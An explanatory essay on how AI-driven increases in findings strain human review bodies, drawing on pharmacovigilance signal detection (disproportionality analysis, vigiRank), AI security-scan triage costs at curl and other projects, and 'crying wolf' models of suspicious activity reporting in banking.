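# When AI Produces More Findings Than Human Oversight Bodies Can Review

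## What do review bodies do, and when are they overwhelmed?

A review body is an institution or group of people that decides whether a reported problem is real, how much it matters and what should follow. Drug-safety agencies collect reports of suspected side effects and work out which ones point to harm caused by a medicine. Software maintainers check reported security flaws, and public catalogues such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describe the flaws they list. In peer review, scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge whether a manuscript is sound enough to publish.

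Review bodies cover different subjects but work in much the same way. A limited number of people with the right expertise check items that arrive from outside. Each item is a finding, whether it is a side-effect report, a claimed software flaw, a paper or an automated flag. A finding may be false, and the review body's job is to decide whether it is true.

### One report, from a hospital ward to a warning label

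Review has four stages: detection, triage, assessment and action. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* (Valdiserra, Mores and colleagues, 2023) gives a fair picture of them by following four similar case reports from a haematologist at a hospital in Rome through the Italian and European systems. In one case, a leukaemia patient received a first infusion of obinutuzumab, an antibody drug, on 12 January 2018. By the next day, the patient's platelets had fallen from 274,000 to 92,000 per cubic millimetre, and the level of D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots leave behind, had risen about thirtyfold. The diagnosis was a symptom-free form of disseminated intravascular coagulation, a disorder in which clotting throughout the bloodstream uses up platelets, so that the patient risks both clots and bleeding. By 19 January the platelets had recovered and the D-dimer was lower than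 before the infusion.

Detection starts when someone notices a possible harm and reports it. Regulators call this voluntary, unsolicited notification a spontaneous report. In Italy it goes first to a local contact person, who has seven days to enter it in the national database, according to *Pharmacovigilance workflow in Europe and Italy and pharmacovigilance terminology*. A single report provides little information, so the Italian Medicines Agency and its regional centres also look for patterns, using a periodic file that lists every pairing of a drug with a reaction. A pairing is marked in red when it has at least three reports and the reaction is reported disproportionately often with that drug. On 9 December 2020 obinutuzumab and the clotting disorder met both conditions. The pairing was now a safety signal, which is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a harm, strong enough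 to need investigation.

Triage is the quick first sorting that determines which findings get a full assessment, and in what order. The Italian reviewers put unexpected and serious reactions first. This reaction was unexpected because the drug's official product information did not mention it, and serious because the disorder can kill. Reviewers can also archive a pairing during triage, but they look at it again when new reports come in.

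Assessment took far more work. Staff from the agency and three regional centres checked each of the four cases for another cause of the disorder. Leukaemia can itself set it off, but usually over a longer period, and the patients' other illnesses and medicines did not account for it. The reviewers found three more reports in the European database. A literature search found only one published case and no observational studies. Laboratory evidence did offer a plausible mechanism, since the drug triggers a burst of inflammatory proteins on the first day of treatment and inflammation promotes clotting. On a standard scale for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, none of the four cases rated higher than "possible". The signal then went to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where a Swedish assessor confirmed that it deserved attention and the EMA's safety committee examined it.

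After action in February 2022, the product information for obinutuzumab now lists the disorder as an uncommon side effect and includes a special warning on managing patients who receive the drug.

Four years passed between the first patient's blood test and the new warning. Some of that time was spent waiting for more reports rather than waiting in a queue, because the rule requires three. The fourteen months from signal to warning are a better guide to how long the checking itself can take, even in a case that Valdiserra and colleagues present as efficient.

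Real procedures are also less tidy than the four stages. EMA divides the European process into six steps, and triage happens more than once. The Italian centres sorted the signal, and the European committee later had to decide whether it needed full assessment and how soon. EMA's *Signal management* lists outcomes ranging from no action, through requests for more data, to urgent restrictions on a medicine.

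The number of reports a review body receives does not by itself establish a safety concern. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of adverse events, which are problems that patients have after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* explains that reviewers have to read the narrative descriptions, remove duplicates, check that each patient really had the condition named and then judge causation. The *December 2025 Safety Roundup* (2025) from the British regulator, the MHRA, describes a problem that a review body would have missed if it had discarded everything rare. The MHRA was adding warnings about raised pressure in the skull to all products containing mesalazine, a drug for bowel disease, although it had very few British reports.

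### Waiting for the alarm

The agency could, in principle, send inspectors to examine patients on every drug instead of relying on a haematologist in Rome to speak up. Political scientists have standard terms for these two approaches. Writing in 1984 about how the US Congress oversees government agencies, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which the overseer inspects directly, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which the overseer waits for people who already know something to report it.

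The case for alarms is mostly that they save the overseer effort. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, observe that direct monitoring takes time the overseer could spend on something more valuable, and that it loses the benefit of delegating the work to specialists. An informed third party has already acquired the relevant knowledge. Alarms may also act as a deterrent. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, summarise the 1984 argument as holding that officials who expect somebody to raise the alarm are less likely to stray, so a legislature that waits for alarms has not necessarily given up its duty.

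Medicines need monitoring after approval because clinical trials test a drug on carefully selected patients for a limited period, and some harms appear only when many more people take it, for longer, alongside other illnesses and drugs. Spontaneous reporting systems date from the aftermath of thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites an analysis in which spontaneous reports formed the basis of 57% of the FDA's new regulatory actions on drug safety in 2009.

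Alarms also have weaknesses. The same paper lists low reporting rates among the system's limitations, along with incomplete and inaccurate reports. People who do report may act out of self-interest. Cameron and Gordon compare them to students, who complain about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one. Cameron and Gordon also describe a "boy who cried wolf" problem, from research on judges whose dissents alert a higher court to a bad ruling. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often, over such marginal matters, that the higher court stops paying attention.

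In their own analysis, which concerns elections, an alarm is useful when the recipient can verify it with almost no effort. That condition also matters outside elections, and very few findings in drug safety, software or science meet it. The alarm saves the review body the work of looking for problems, but the body still has to check them, as the months of work on obinutuzumab show.

A review body that waits for reports also lets everyone who can send one determine its workload. An inspector on patrol, by contrast, decides how many files to open each week.

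Most systems mix the two methods. The FDA takes in reports and also runs Sentinel, which uses insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people to look for drug harms. Sentinel is closer to a patrol, and the FDA describes it as a complement to the reports.

### Counting the mistakes

Any screening method, human or automated, makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a flagged item that turns out not to be a real problem, and a false negative is a real problem that the method missed. Suppose a program screens 1,000 side-effect reports and flags 80 for experts to read. Of the 1,000 reports, 50 describe harm that a medicine really caused.

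| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No real problem | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined items that have the problem, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of real problems that get flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The other 40 flagged items are false positives, and the 10 problems that weren't flagged are false negatives.

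Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall hurts the patients whose reports nobody reads. Low recall is also harder to detect. Experts who work through all 80 flagged reports will find that half were false alarms, but they can only discover the 10 that the program missed by reading reports it didn't flag.

### Too much to review

Review capacity is the number of findings that a body can properly assess, rather than skim, in a given time. It depends on things that change slowly, such as how many specialists the body employs and how often they can meet. The Italian reviewers discuss possible signals at at least four regular meetings a year, two for vaccines and two for all other medicines. They can call extra meetings in an emergency, which adds some capacity, but a limited amount.

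A review body's backlog is the findings it has received but not yet assessed. Having one is normal. A team that can assess 50 reports a week and receives 70 in a bad week will have 20 left over. If arrivals then drop to 40 a week, it can clear those 20 in two weeks. The team is busy, but no report waits long.

A review body is overwhelmed when arrivals exceed its capacity for long enough that it must delay, shorten or abandon some reviews. The size of the backlog is an incomplete guide, because a body that has halved the time it gives each report may have no backlog at all. Deadlines encourage shorter reviews. European rules give the assessor who confirms a signal 30 days to do so, which leaves little room for delay and some temptation to hurry. Public promises can have the same effect. The MHRA tells people who report a side effect that a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists rapidly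 assesses every report, so the team must spend time on each one, however little it contains.

For a long time, the effort of writing a report gave most review bodies some protection that they did not have to design. A doctor had to find an hour, a programmer had to understand the flaw well enough to describe it, and a scientist had to draft the paper. This limited the number of reports and probably improved their quality, because people rarely put that much work into a complaint they do not believe in.

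AI removes much of that limit. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that institutions relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit volume, and that recipients cannot keep up once that difficulty is gone. Its opening example is the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-made. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and submitted the output. Schneier and Sanders see the same pressure on academic journals, AI conferences, courts and open-source software. Their essay gives examples but does not measure the increase in any of these places, so judging how bad the problem is in each field requires evidence about that field.

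Some of the extra volume is welcome. Schneier and Sanders point out that wealthy people could always hire help with their writing, and that AI now gives similar help to everyone, including scientists whose first language is not English. In drug safety, where too few people report, a tool that turned a patient's rough notes into a complete report could bring in cases that would otherwise go unreported. But reviewers have to read correct findings as well as false ones, so better detection can lengthen a queue.

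Review bodies can't easily solve the problem by separating human reports from machine-made ones. *Clarkesworld* reopened and says it can tell the two apart well enough, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep doing so. The distinction would be of limited use to a drug regulator anyway, because a patient may have used AI to describe a real reaction, and a sincere doctor may have blamed the wrong drug in a report written without AI. Somebody has to check the claim itself, which takes about as long as it did when reports were hard to write.

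## Why can better AI detection still increase the backlog?

Suppose a review body can assess 100 findings a week and receives 120. Its backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. If reviewers take findings in order of arrival, a finding that arrives then waits more than ten weeks for review. Even if arrivals then drop to 90 a week, the backlog shrinks by only ten a week and takes two years to clear.

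The sum is the same whether the findings are correct or false, provided they take as long to check.

### Delays below full capacity

Trouble starts before arrivals reach capacity, because findings come in bunches and some take much longer to assess than others. The simplest standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is:

average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

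With both rates per week, the answer is in weeks, and it includes the assessment as well as the wait for it. For a team that can assess 100 findings in a 40-hour week, it gives these delays:

| Arrivals per week | Average time in system | Average number of findings in system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (2 working hours) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (1 working day) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week (5 working days) | 99 |

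Going from 80 to 95 findings a week adds six hours to the average delay, and going from 95 to 99 adds four working days. Assessment takes 24 minutes on average in all three cases, and the rest is waiting. A team that receives 80 findings a week has a fifth of its time free, and that slack keeps the average delay down to two hours.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. Findings arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Assessment times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The team works like a single reviewer who takes findings one at a time, in order of arrival, and never abandons one.

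Real queues violate all of these assumptions. Delays are longer when reports arrive in waves, such as after the release of a new scanning tool, and shorter when assessment times are more uniform. If several reviewers work in parallel, each assessment takes longer, but the wait still climbs steeply as arrivals approach capacity. The figures are long-run averages, and at 99 arrivals a week a queue would take years to settle to its average. At 100 or more it never settles, and the formula no longer applies.

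The exact delays matter less than how steeply they rise near capacity. If a review body is already close to capacity, a few more findings a week can turn a tolerable delay into a bad one, and a better detector can easily produce that many.

### Fewer mistakes, more flags

A more accurate detector can add to the work when people use it on more material. If the material stays the same, it reduces the work because it raises fewer false alarms.

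If 5% of 1,000 items are real problems, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce 140 flags, of which 45 are correct and 95 are false. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 32% even though it classifies 90% of all items correctly, because harmless items outnumber real problems by 19 to 1.

Now cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, and then scan ten times as many items.

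| | Items scanned | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 1,000 | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Better detector, same items | 1,000 | 45 | about 10 | about 55 | 83% |
| Better detector, ten times the items | 10,000 | 450 | 95 | 545 | 83% |

If these are weekly figures, a team that can assess 100 findings a week falls behind with the old detector, keeps up easily with the better one on the same items, and falls much further behind once the scan expands. The first and last rows have the same number of false flags, so all 405 additional flags are real problems. Even a detector with no false alarms would leave the team with 450 findings a week on the expanded scan. The better detector produces as many flags as the old one did once the scan reaches about 2,600 items, well before it grows tenfold.

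The example assumes that real problems are as common in the extra 9,000 items as in the first 1,000. People often scan the most suspicious material first, so real problems will probably become rarer as they go on. If only 0.5% of the extra items were real problems, the better detector would produce about 185 flags in total, at a precision of 46%. That is far fewer flags than in the example, but still more than the 140 that the team already couldn't handle.

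In the original example, the larger scan also finds ten times as many real problems. Those problems existed before the scan, so a longer queue may just mean that the scan has found more of them. But finding them does no good until somebody assesses them.

### What the scan costs and what the checking costs

People scan more because scanning has become cheap. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) cites an example from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. Contrast ran a simple AI scan over a business application of 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in AI provider fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them marked high severity. Contrast puts the cost of triaging the findings at about $128,000, some 400 times the cost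 of the scan.

This figure comes from Contrast, which sells a rival approach that watches software while it runs, so it has an interest in making AI scans look expensive. Contrast estimated the $128,000 by multiplying 3,560 findings by half an hour each, at $72 an hour for a security engineer, and concedes that many of the findings are not worth triaging. Reviewing only the high-severity ones would cost $36,000. But half an hour may be too little for a finding that deserves proper assessment, since Stenberg reports that each one takes "hours to days" at curl. The ratio of 400 is therefore rough, but the gap would remain large under any plausible assumptions about this scan.

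Contrast also argues that smarter AI only shifts the cost from engineers to computing. Based on a partial run, it estimates that a more careful scan of the same application, with separate AI agents for each class of flaw, would cost between $65,000 and $150,000 including triage. But Contrast's second test, on an application of 50,000 lines, suggests that paying more for detection can save reviewers' time and lower the total cost, at least on a small program. The simple scan cost $3 and returned 36 findings, while the careful one cost $50 and returned 8. With an engineer's time at $36 per finding, the totals are about $1,300 for the simple scan and $340 for the careful one. The careful scan also caught the two clearest real flaws in the test, which the simple scan missed.

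But the person who runs a scan often isn't the person who has to read the results, so they have little reason to pay $50 when $3 will do. A weekly scan can also keep adding to the queue even if the code hasn't changed. When Contrast ran the simple scan three times on identical code, only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings turned up every time.

Review bodies can also use AI. In the first half of 2026, the software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. That was more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic responded with an AI triage system that costs about $2 a report and, by the company's own count, matches its engineers' judgments 85% of the time. At that price, a first sorting of Contrast's 3,560 findings would cost about $7,000, which is far less than $128,000 but more than twenty times the cost of the scan.

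### False findings, duplicates and trivial findings

False findings, duplicates, and true but unimportant findings can all take up a review body's time and lengthen its queue. A measure that removes one kind may not reduce the others.

False findings can be complete inventions. Stenberg shows a report on curl in which the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash were all made up. The remedy is to ask for evidence that is hard to fake. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other open-source cloud software, tells people to send a working proof of concept, code that shows how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Reports without one get the lowest priority.

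Someone still has to run the code submitted as proof. CNCF has received proofs that don't compile, and others that attack an AI-written imitation of the project's software instead of the software itself. Requiring proof also works better in some fields than others. A drug regulator can ask for more clinical detail about a patient's reaction, but it can't ask for the reaction to be reproduced.

Duplicate reports have multiplied because many people now run the same tools on the same code. Asking for proof doesn't filter them out, since ten people can each send a working demonstration of the same flaw. Reviewers need a way to match each new report against existing ones before an expert starts on it, so that the tenth copy takes minutes to handle instead of hours. Reporters can't do much of this matching themselves, because projects usually keep security reports private until they have a fix.

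Matching reports takes particular care in drug safety because two reports about one patient are duplicates, while reports of the same reaction in two patients are separate evidence. The Italian rule requires at least three reports for a signal, so mistakenly merging reports about different patients could hide a real signal, and missing a duplicate could create a false one.

Trivial findings are harder to deal with, because every statement in the report may be correct. CNCF gives the example of a privileged action in software that already requires full administrator rights to use. The behavior is real, but an attacker gains nothing from it. Working this out can still take hours or days. Requiring proof won't filter these reports out, because the demonstration will work. Checking for duplicates may not help either, because there may be no earlier report to match.

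It helps to decide in advance which findings matter. CNCF advises projects to publish a threat model listing the attacks the software should withstand and the kinds of bug that don't count as vulnerabilities. It also asks reporters to check their findings against the model. An oversight body that can't rule out whole categories this way needs to rank its findings by priority.

Better detection should reduce false findings, but it doesn't reduce duplicates and may well increase trivial findings, because a more sensitive tool detects smaller problems. Stenberg observes that newly found flaws tend to be less serious and that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. At curl, mostly accurate reports replaced false ones during 2026, but the volume stayed high.

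Reviewers have to examine a report to learn which of these it is. CNCF describes serious vulnerabilities mixed in with low-quality reports, so maintainers can't discard them all. It suggests that projects count valid and invalid reports, record the severity of each and track how long triage takes. These records would help a project choose a remedy. For instance, if most of its reports are valid but minor, requiring stronger proof will achieve little.

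### Crying wolf

Reporters can also flood a review body because they fear the consequences of staying silent. Economists have studied this most closely in banking. Many countries require banks to notify the authorities of transactions that might be money laundering, which means moving money to hide its criminal origin. In the United States, banks send these notices, called suspicious activity reports, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

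*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) offered the first formal model of how fines for failing to report can backfire. In the model, a bank handles a transaction that may be money laundering. If it pays for an investigation, it gets a signal that is usually right, and it then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. From a report, the authorities learn that the bank was suspicious but not how suspicious. If they later uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank, but they never fine it for reporting an innocent customer.

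A bank that receives a reassuring signal must therefore weigh the cost of filing a report, *c*, against the average cost of staying silent, *q* × *I* × *F*. Here *q* is the probability that the transaction is laundering despite the signal, *I* is the probability that the authorities find out, and *F* is the fine. Once the fine exceeds *c* / (*q* × *I*), reporting every transaction is cheaper for the bank, whatever the signal.

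Suppose that 10 of a bank's 1,000 transactions involve laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal flags 9 of the 10 laundering transactions and 99 of the 990 honest ones. If the bank reports only those 108 transactions, one report in twelve involves laundering. The remaining 892 transactions include one case of laundering, so *q* is 1 in 892. If a report costs $100 and the authorities uncover a tenth of unreported laundering, the threshold is a fine of about $892,000. With a larger fine, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, and one report in a hundred involves laundering. That is the rate among all transactions, so the reports no longer help the authorities identify launderers.

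Fines can also be too small to make banks investigate. In Takáts's model, prosecutions rise as fines increase from zero, then fall back to their starting level as fines keep rising. Very high fines are worse than none, because just as many launderers escape and banks have also paid for monitoring and paperwork. Takáts recommends lower fines, temporary exemptions from fines for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report.

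Better detection has two opposite effects on the threshold in this model. A more accurate signal raises it by giving the bank more confidence to stay silent. Cheaper reports lower it, and Takáts warned that new technology might set off crying wolf in this way. In the example above, suppose AI makes the signal right 99% of the time and cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $5. The threshold falls from $892,000 to about $490,000, so a smaller fine is enough to make the bank report everybody, even though its detector is much better.

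### Do banks really cry wolf?

Takáts tested the idea on US data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

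These facts fit the model, but they are a few national totals, and Takáts calls the evidence "scattered". The sixfold increase includes fines on individuals as well as institutions. Prosecutors may also have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

Data on individual banks give a stricter test, and the best of it comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed about 18% more reports. The increase came from inspections that led to action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated as important rose about as much as those it rated as unimportant, and the important share did not change significantly.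 If the banks had been reporting indiscriminately, the extra reports should have been mostly poor ones.

Less reassuringly, the share of reports that banks labelled high risk rose by about seven percentage points after an inspection, without a matching change in the intelligence unit's ratings. Gara and colleagues work for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections. The authorities also did not choose banks to inspect at random.

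In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, after the country had asked banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. They conclude that false reports probably increased while missed laundering fell, so the system became less accurate but a stronger deterrent. However, they did not observe the missed cases and inferred the trend from a theoretical model.

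The Italian inspections are weaker evidence against Takáts's model than they may seem. In the model, more pressure improves reporting up to a threshold and ruins it only beyond that, and Italian banks in 2012 may have been below the threshold. The inspections do count against the simpler belief that any increase in pressure on reporters will overwhelm the authorities with useless reports.

Suspicious activity reports in the US have continued to rise, from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, or about 92,000 a week, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators handle this volume by searching the reports as a database, and they ran more than 63.9 million searches of these and related financial records in 2025. Of the cases that criminal investigators at the US tax agency opened that year, 88.6% had at least one such record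 on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one.

In Takáts's model, a report is useful only if it points to a suspect when it arrives. In a searchable archive, a report that nobody read at the time can still help an investigator who searches for a name in it years later, so dilution does less harm. FinCEN gives no figure for the share of reports that anyone reads or follows up, so it is unclear whether the average report is becoming less useful. An archive would work poorly for software flaws, because maintainers need to fix a flaw before an attacker finds it.

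The number of reports doesn't always grow. The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in 2024–25, down 0.6% from the previous year, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that such reports helped the authorities deny suspects £230.4 million in assets in the year ending 2023, or 36% of the total, so they still contain useful information.

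American regulators are now moving towards lighter penalties, close to what Takáts advised. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed that a bank with a properly designed anti-laundering programme should generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic" failure to run it, as its *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If banks have been filing out of fear, such rules should reduce the number of reports and raise the share that point to real laundering. That effect may be hard to see, though, because FinCEN would also count the effective use of AI in a bank's favour, and banks that monitor more transactions with better tools may file more reports even as they have less to fear.

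## How do drug-safety agencies choose which reports to examine?

Drug-safety agencies also store far more reports than anyone reads closely. A tax investigator can search an archive for a suspect's name, but a drug-safety agency has to work out from the reports which drug to suspect. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects, holds 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs a broader database for the World Health Organization, VigiBase, which had more than 21 million reports from 136 countries by late 2019.

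A report needs only four things to enter these databases: an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction, a suspect medicine and an identifiable reporter (Păcurariu, 2018, *The role of signal detection in Pharmacovigilance*). The dose, the dates and the patient's medical history are optional, although a reviewer needs them to judge whether the drug caused the reaction.

One such report rarely shows whether the drug caused the reaction, so agencies look for drugs and reactions that are reported together more often than expected, as the Italian reviewers did with obinutuzumab.

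### How often is too often?

The usual method, disproportionality analysis, compares the reports on one drug with those on all other drugs. For example, an invented database might hold 100,000 reports, 200 of them about drug X.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 992 | 98,808 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

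The reporting odds ratio divides the odds of liver failure among drug X's reports by the odds among the rest:

reporting odds ratio = (8 / 192) / (992 / 98,808) ≈ 4.2

With only eight reports, chance could explain part of this excess, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 2.0 to 8.4. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* attributes to EMA the rule that a pair stands out if the lower end of the interval is at least 1 and there are at least three reports. Drug X and liver failure meet both conditions.

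Uppsala uses a different measure, the information component. It compares the observed number of reports with the number to expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Liver failure makes up 1% of the whole database, so 200 reports on drug X should include two cases:

information component = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(8.5 / 2.5) ≈ 1.8

An information component of zero means there were as many reports as expected, and each extra point means a doubling. The added halves keep the measure from becoming extreme when numbers are tiny. One report where 0.01 were expected is a hundredfold excess, but its information component is only 1.6, equivalent to about a threefold excess. A pair stands out if the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero, as it is for drug X, where the lower end is about 0.6.

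### Why a high ratio doesn't prove harm

Both measures describe reports, which are a poor guide to how many patients a drug has hurt. Eight cases of liver failure among a thousand users would be alarming, but eight among ten million might be fewer than expected by chance. The table would look the same in both cases because it doesn't count people who took the drug without harm. Păcurariu cites a review that found as many as 90% of reactions, even serious ones, may go unreported.

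Patients on one drug may also differ from patients on others. A hepatitis drug will get reports of liver failure because its users have diseased livers. Publicity can raise the number of reports too. If a news story prompts another 16 patients on drug X to report liver failure, the reporting odds ratio triples to about 12.5, though the drug's risk has not changed.

A low ratio doesn't prove safety either, because a large number of reports about one drug can hide a problem with another. Suppose another drug attracts 4,000 additional reports of liver failure. Liver failure now looks common across the database, and drug X's ratio falls from 4.2 to 0.8, although nothing about drug X has changed. Analysts can leave the other drug out of the comparison, but somebody has to notice the distortion first.

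Health records avoid some of these problems because they also include patients who had no reaction. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 over heart risks. Păcurariu cites a calculation that monitoring the records of 100 million patients would have exposed the risk within three months.

So a high ratio is a reason to look at the reports. But a large database produces many high ratios, and agencies need another way to decide which to look at first.

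### vigiRank: scoring the quality of the reports

Three vague reports can produce the same reporting odds ratio as three detailed ones. A doctor would trust the detailed reports more, so the Uppsala Monitoring Centre built vigiRank, a statistical model that partly accounts for how detailed the reports are.

Its developers trained it on 264 pairs of drugs and reactions that EMA had investigated as safety signals between 2003 and 2007, and on 5,280 random pairs for which the product information listed neither the reaction nor a similar one. They used VigiBase as it stood at the end of 2004, when only 30 of the 264 signals had led to regulatory action, so that the model would learn to recognize problems while they were still emerging.

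From a longer list of candidate features, the fitting procedure kept five and gave the others a weight of zero. The five inputs are:

- the number of reports with nearly complete information
- the number of recent reports, meaning those from the last three years
- the number of reports with a written account of what happened
- the number of countries where the pair turns up more often than expected
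- whether reporting is disproportionate, either in the whole database or in a part of it, such as one age group.

The model doesn't use the raw counts. It converts each into a value that rises quickly at first and then levels off, so that a pair with hundreds of reports doesn't automatically beat one with six good ones. Recent reports work in the opposite direction, with a penalty for having too few. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results to a constant of −3.45 and converts the total, *x*, into a score:

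score = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a fictional example of a drug and a suspected reaction that appear together in eight reports. Three reports are nearly complete, three are recent and three include a written account. Four countries report the pair more than expected, and reporting is disproportionate. The total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. The highest possible score is 0.34, and a pair supported only by disproportionate reporting scores 0.023.

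The score is only good for ranking, even though it looks like a probability, because real signals were much more common in the model's training data (one pair in 21) than they are among all the pairs in VigiBase.

The model also measures how much information a report contains, but not what that information implies about the drug. A report that gives the date when symptoms began gets the same credit whether the timing implicates the drug or clears it. Experts attach great importance to cases in which a reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, but the fitted model gives this feature no weight, possibly because the database records it unreliably.

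In the retrospective test, vigiRank did somewhat better than the alternatives. Given one real signal and one harmless pair chosen at random, it ranked the real signal higher 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the information component and 70.7% for a simple count of reports. These figures come from cross-validation, in which the developers repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest.

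One of the three real signals that vigiRank ranked lowest linked nelfinavir, an HIV drug, to a skin disorder called erythema multiforme. In five cases the reaction had subsided after the patient stopped taking the drug. A clinician might well have found this persuasive, but it does not raise a vigiRank score.

### The first real use

Uppsala used vigiRank in May 2014. It looked at new drugs and serious types of reaction, and considered only drug-reaction pairs with at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. Staff spent about two weeks making quick initial assessments, from the highest score down, and sent the most promising pairs to clinical experts for in-depth assessment. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when staff instead checked pairs whose information component had just become convincingly positive.

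| | Information component, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 1,592 | 194 |
| In-depth assessments | 215 | 18 |
| Signals | 19 (1.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| Initial assessments per signal | 84 | 32 |
| In-depth assessments per signal | 11 | 3 |

The percentages measure precision, which Caster and colleagues emphasise that vigiRank raised by a factor of more than two and a half. The last row may matter more to a busy agency, because in-depth assessments take far more work. Experts examined eleven pairs in depth for each signal they found with the older method, compared with three with vigiRank.

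The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the estimate is based on only six signals, and a couple more or fewer would change it considerably. Uppsala also brought in a larger and more varied group of assessors in 2014, though Caster and colleagues argue that this would mostly affect which pairs went forward, not whether the experts then judged them to be signals.

The comparison also favours vigiRank because its assessors took only the highest-scoring pairs, stopping at a score of 0.061, while the earlier assessors checked whatever crossed a threshold. Taking only the top of any reasonable ranking will raise precision. Nobody assessed the pairs further down the list, so the trial doesn't show how many real problems were there.

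### Two drugs at once

The workload grows much faster when agencies look for reactions caused by two drugs together. *A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance* (Hult, Sartori and colleagues, 2020) searched 13.6 million VigiBase reports and found 7.4 million different combinations of two drugs and a reaction. A statistical model ranked the combinations by signs of an interaction, such as a reporter's suspicion that the drugs had interacted.

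The top 50,000 combinations were far too many to assess, so the team filtered them in stages. Keeping only serious reactions with a recent report and reports from at least two countries left 40% of them. Removing known interactions, known side effects and some unusable categories left 14%, or about 7,000 combinations. A group of 21 assessors set aside eight days to review these. After about two days, they had checked 129 combinations without finding one worth an in-depth assessment. The team then added a filter that favoured combinations with at least three written accounts or some limited support in a reference database, which left 6%.

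The assessors reviewed 691 combinations, which involved 407 pairs of drugs. They closed 157 pairs because the interaction was already known, although the filters should have removed such cases. They closed another 232 for other reasons, mostly weak evidence, and kept eight under review while waiting for more reports. The remaining ten went on to in-depth assessment, and three became published signals.

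One of the three was a suspected interaction between the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots. It rested on five well-documented reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Rosuvastatin can cause this by itself, but three of the patients had taken it for months or years without trouble before adding ticagrelor, a sequence that a count of reports can't show.

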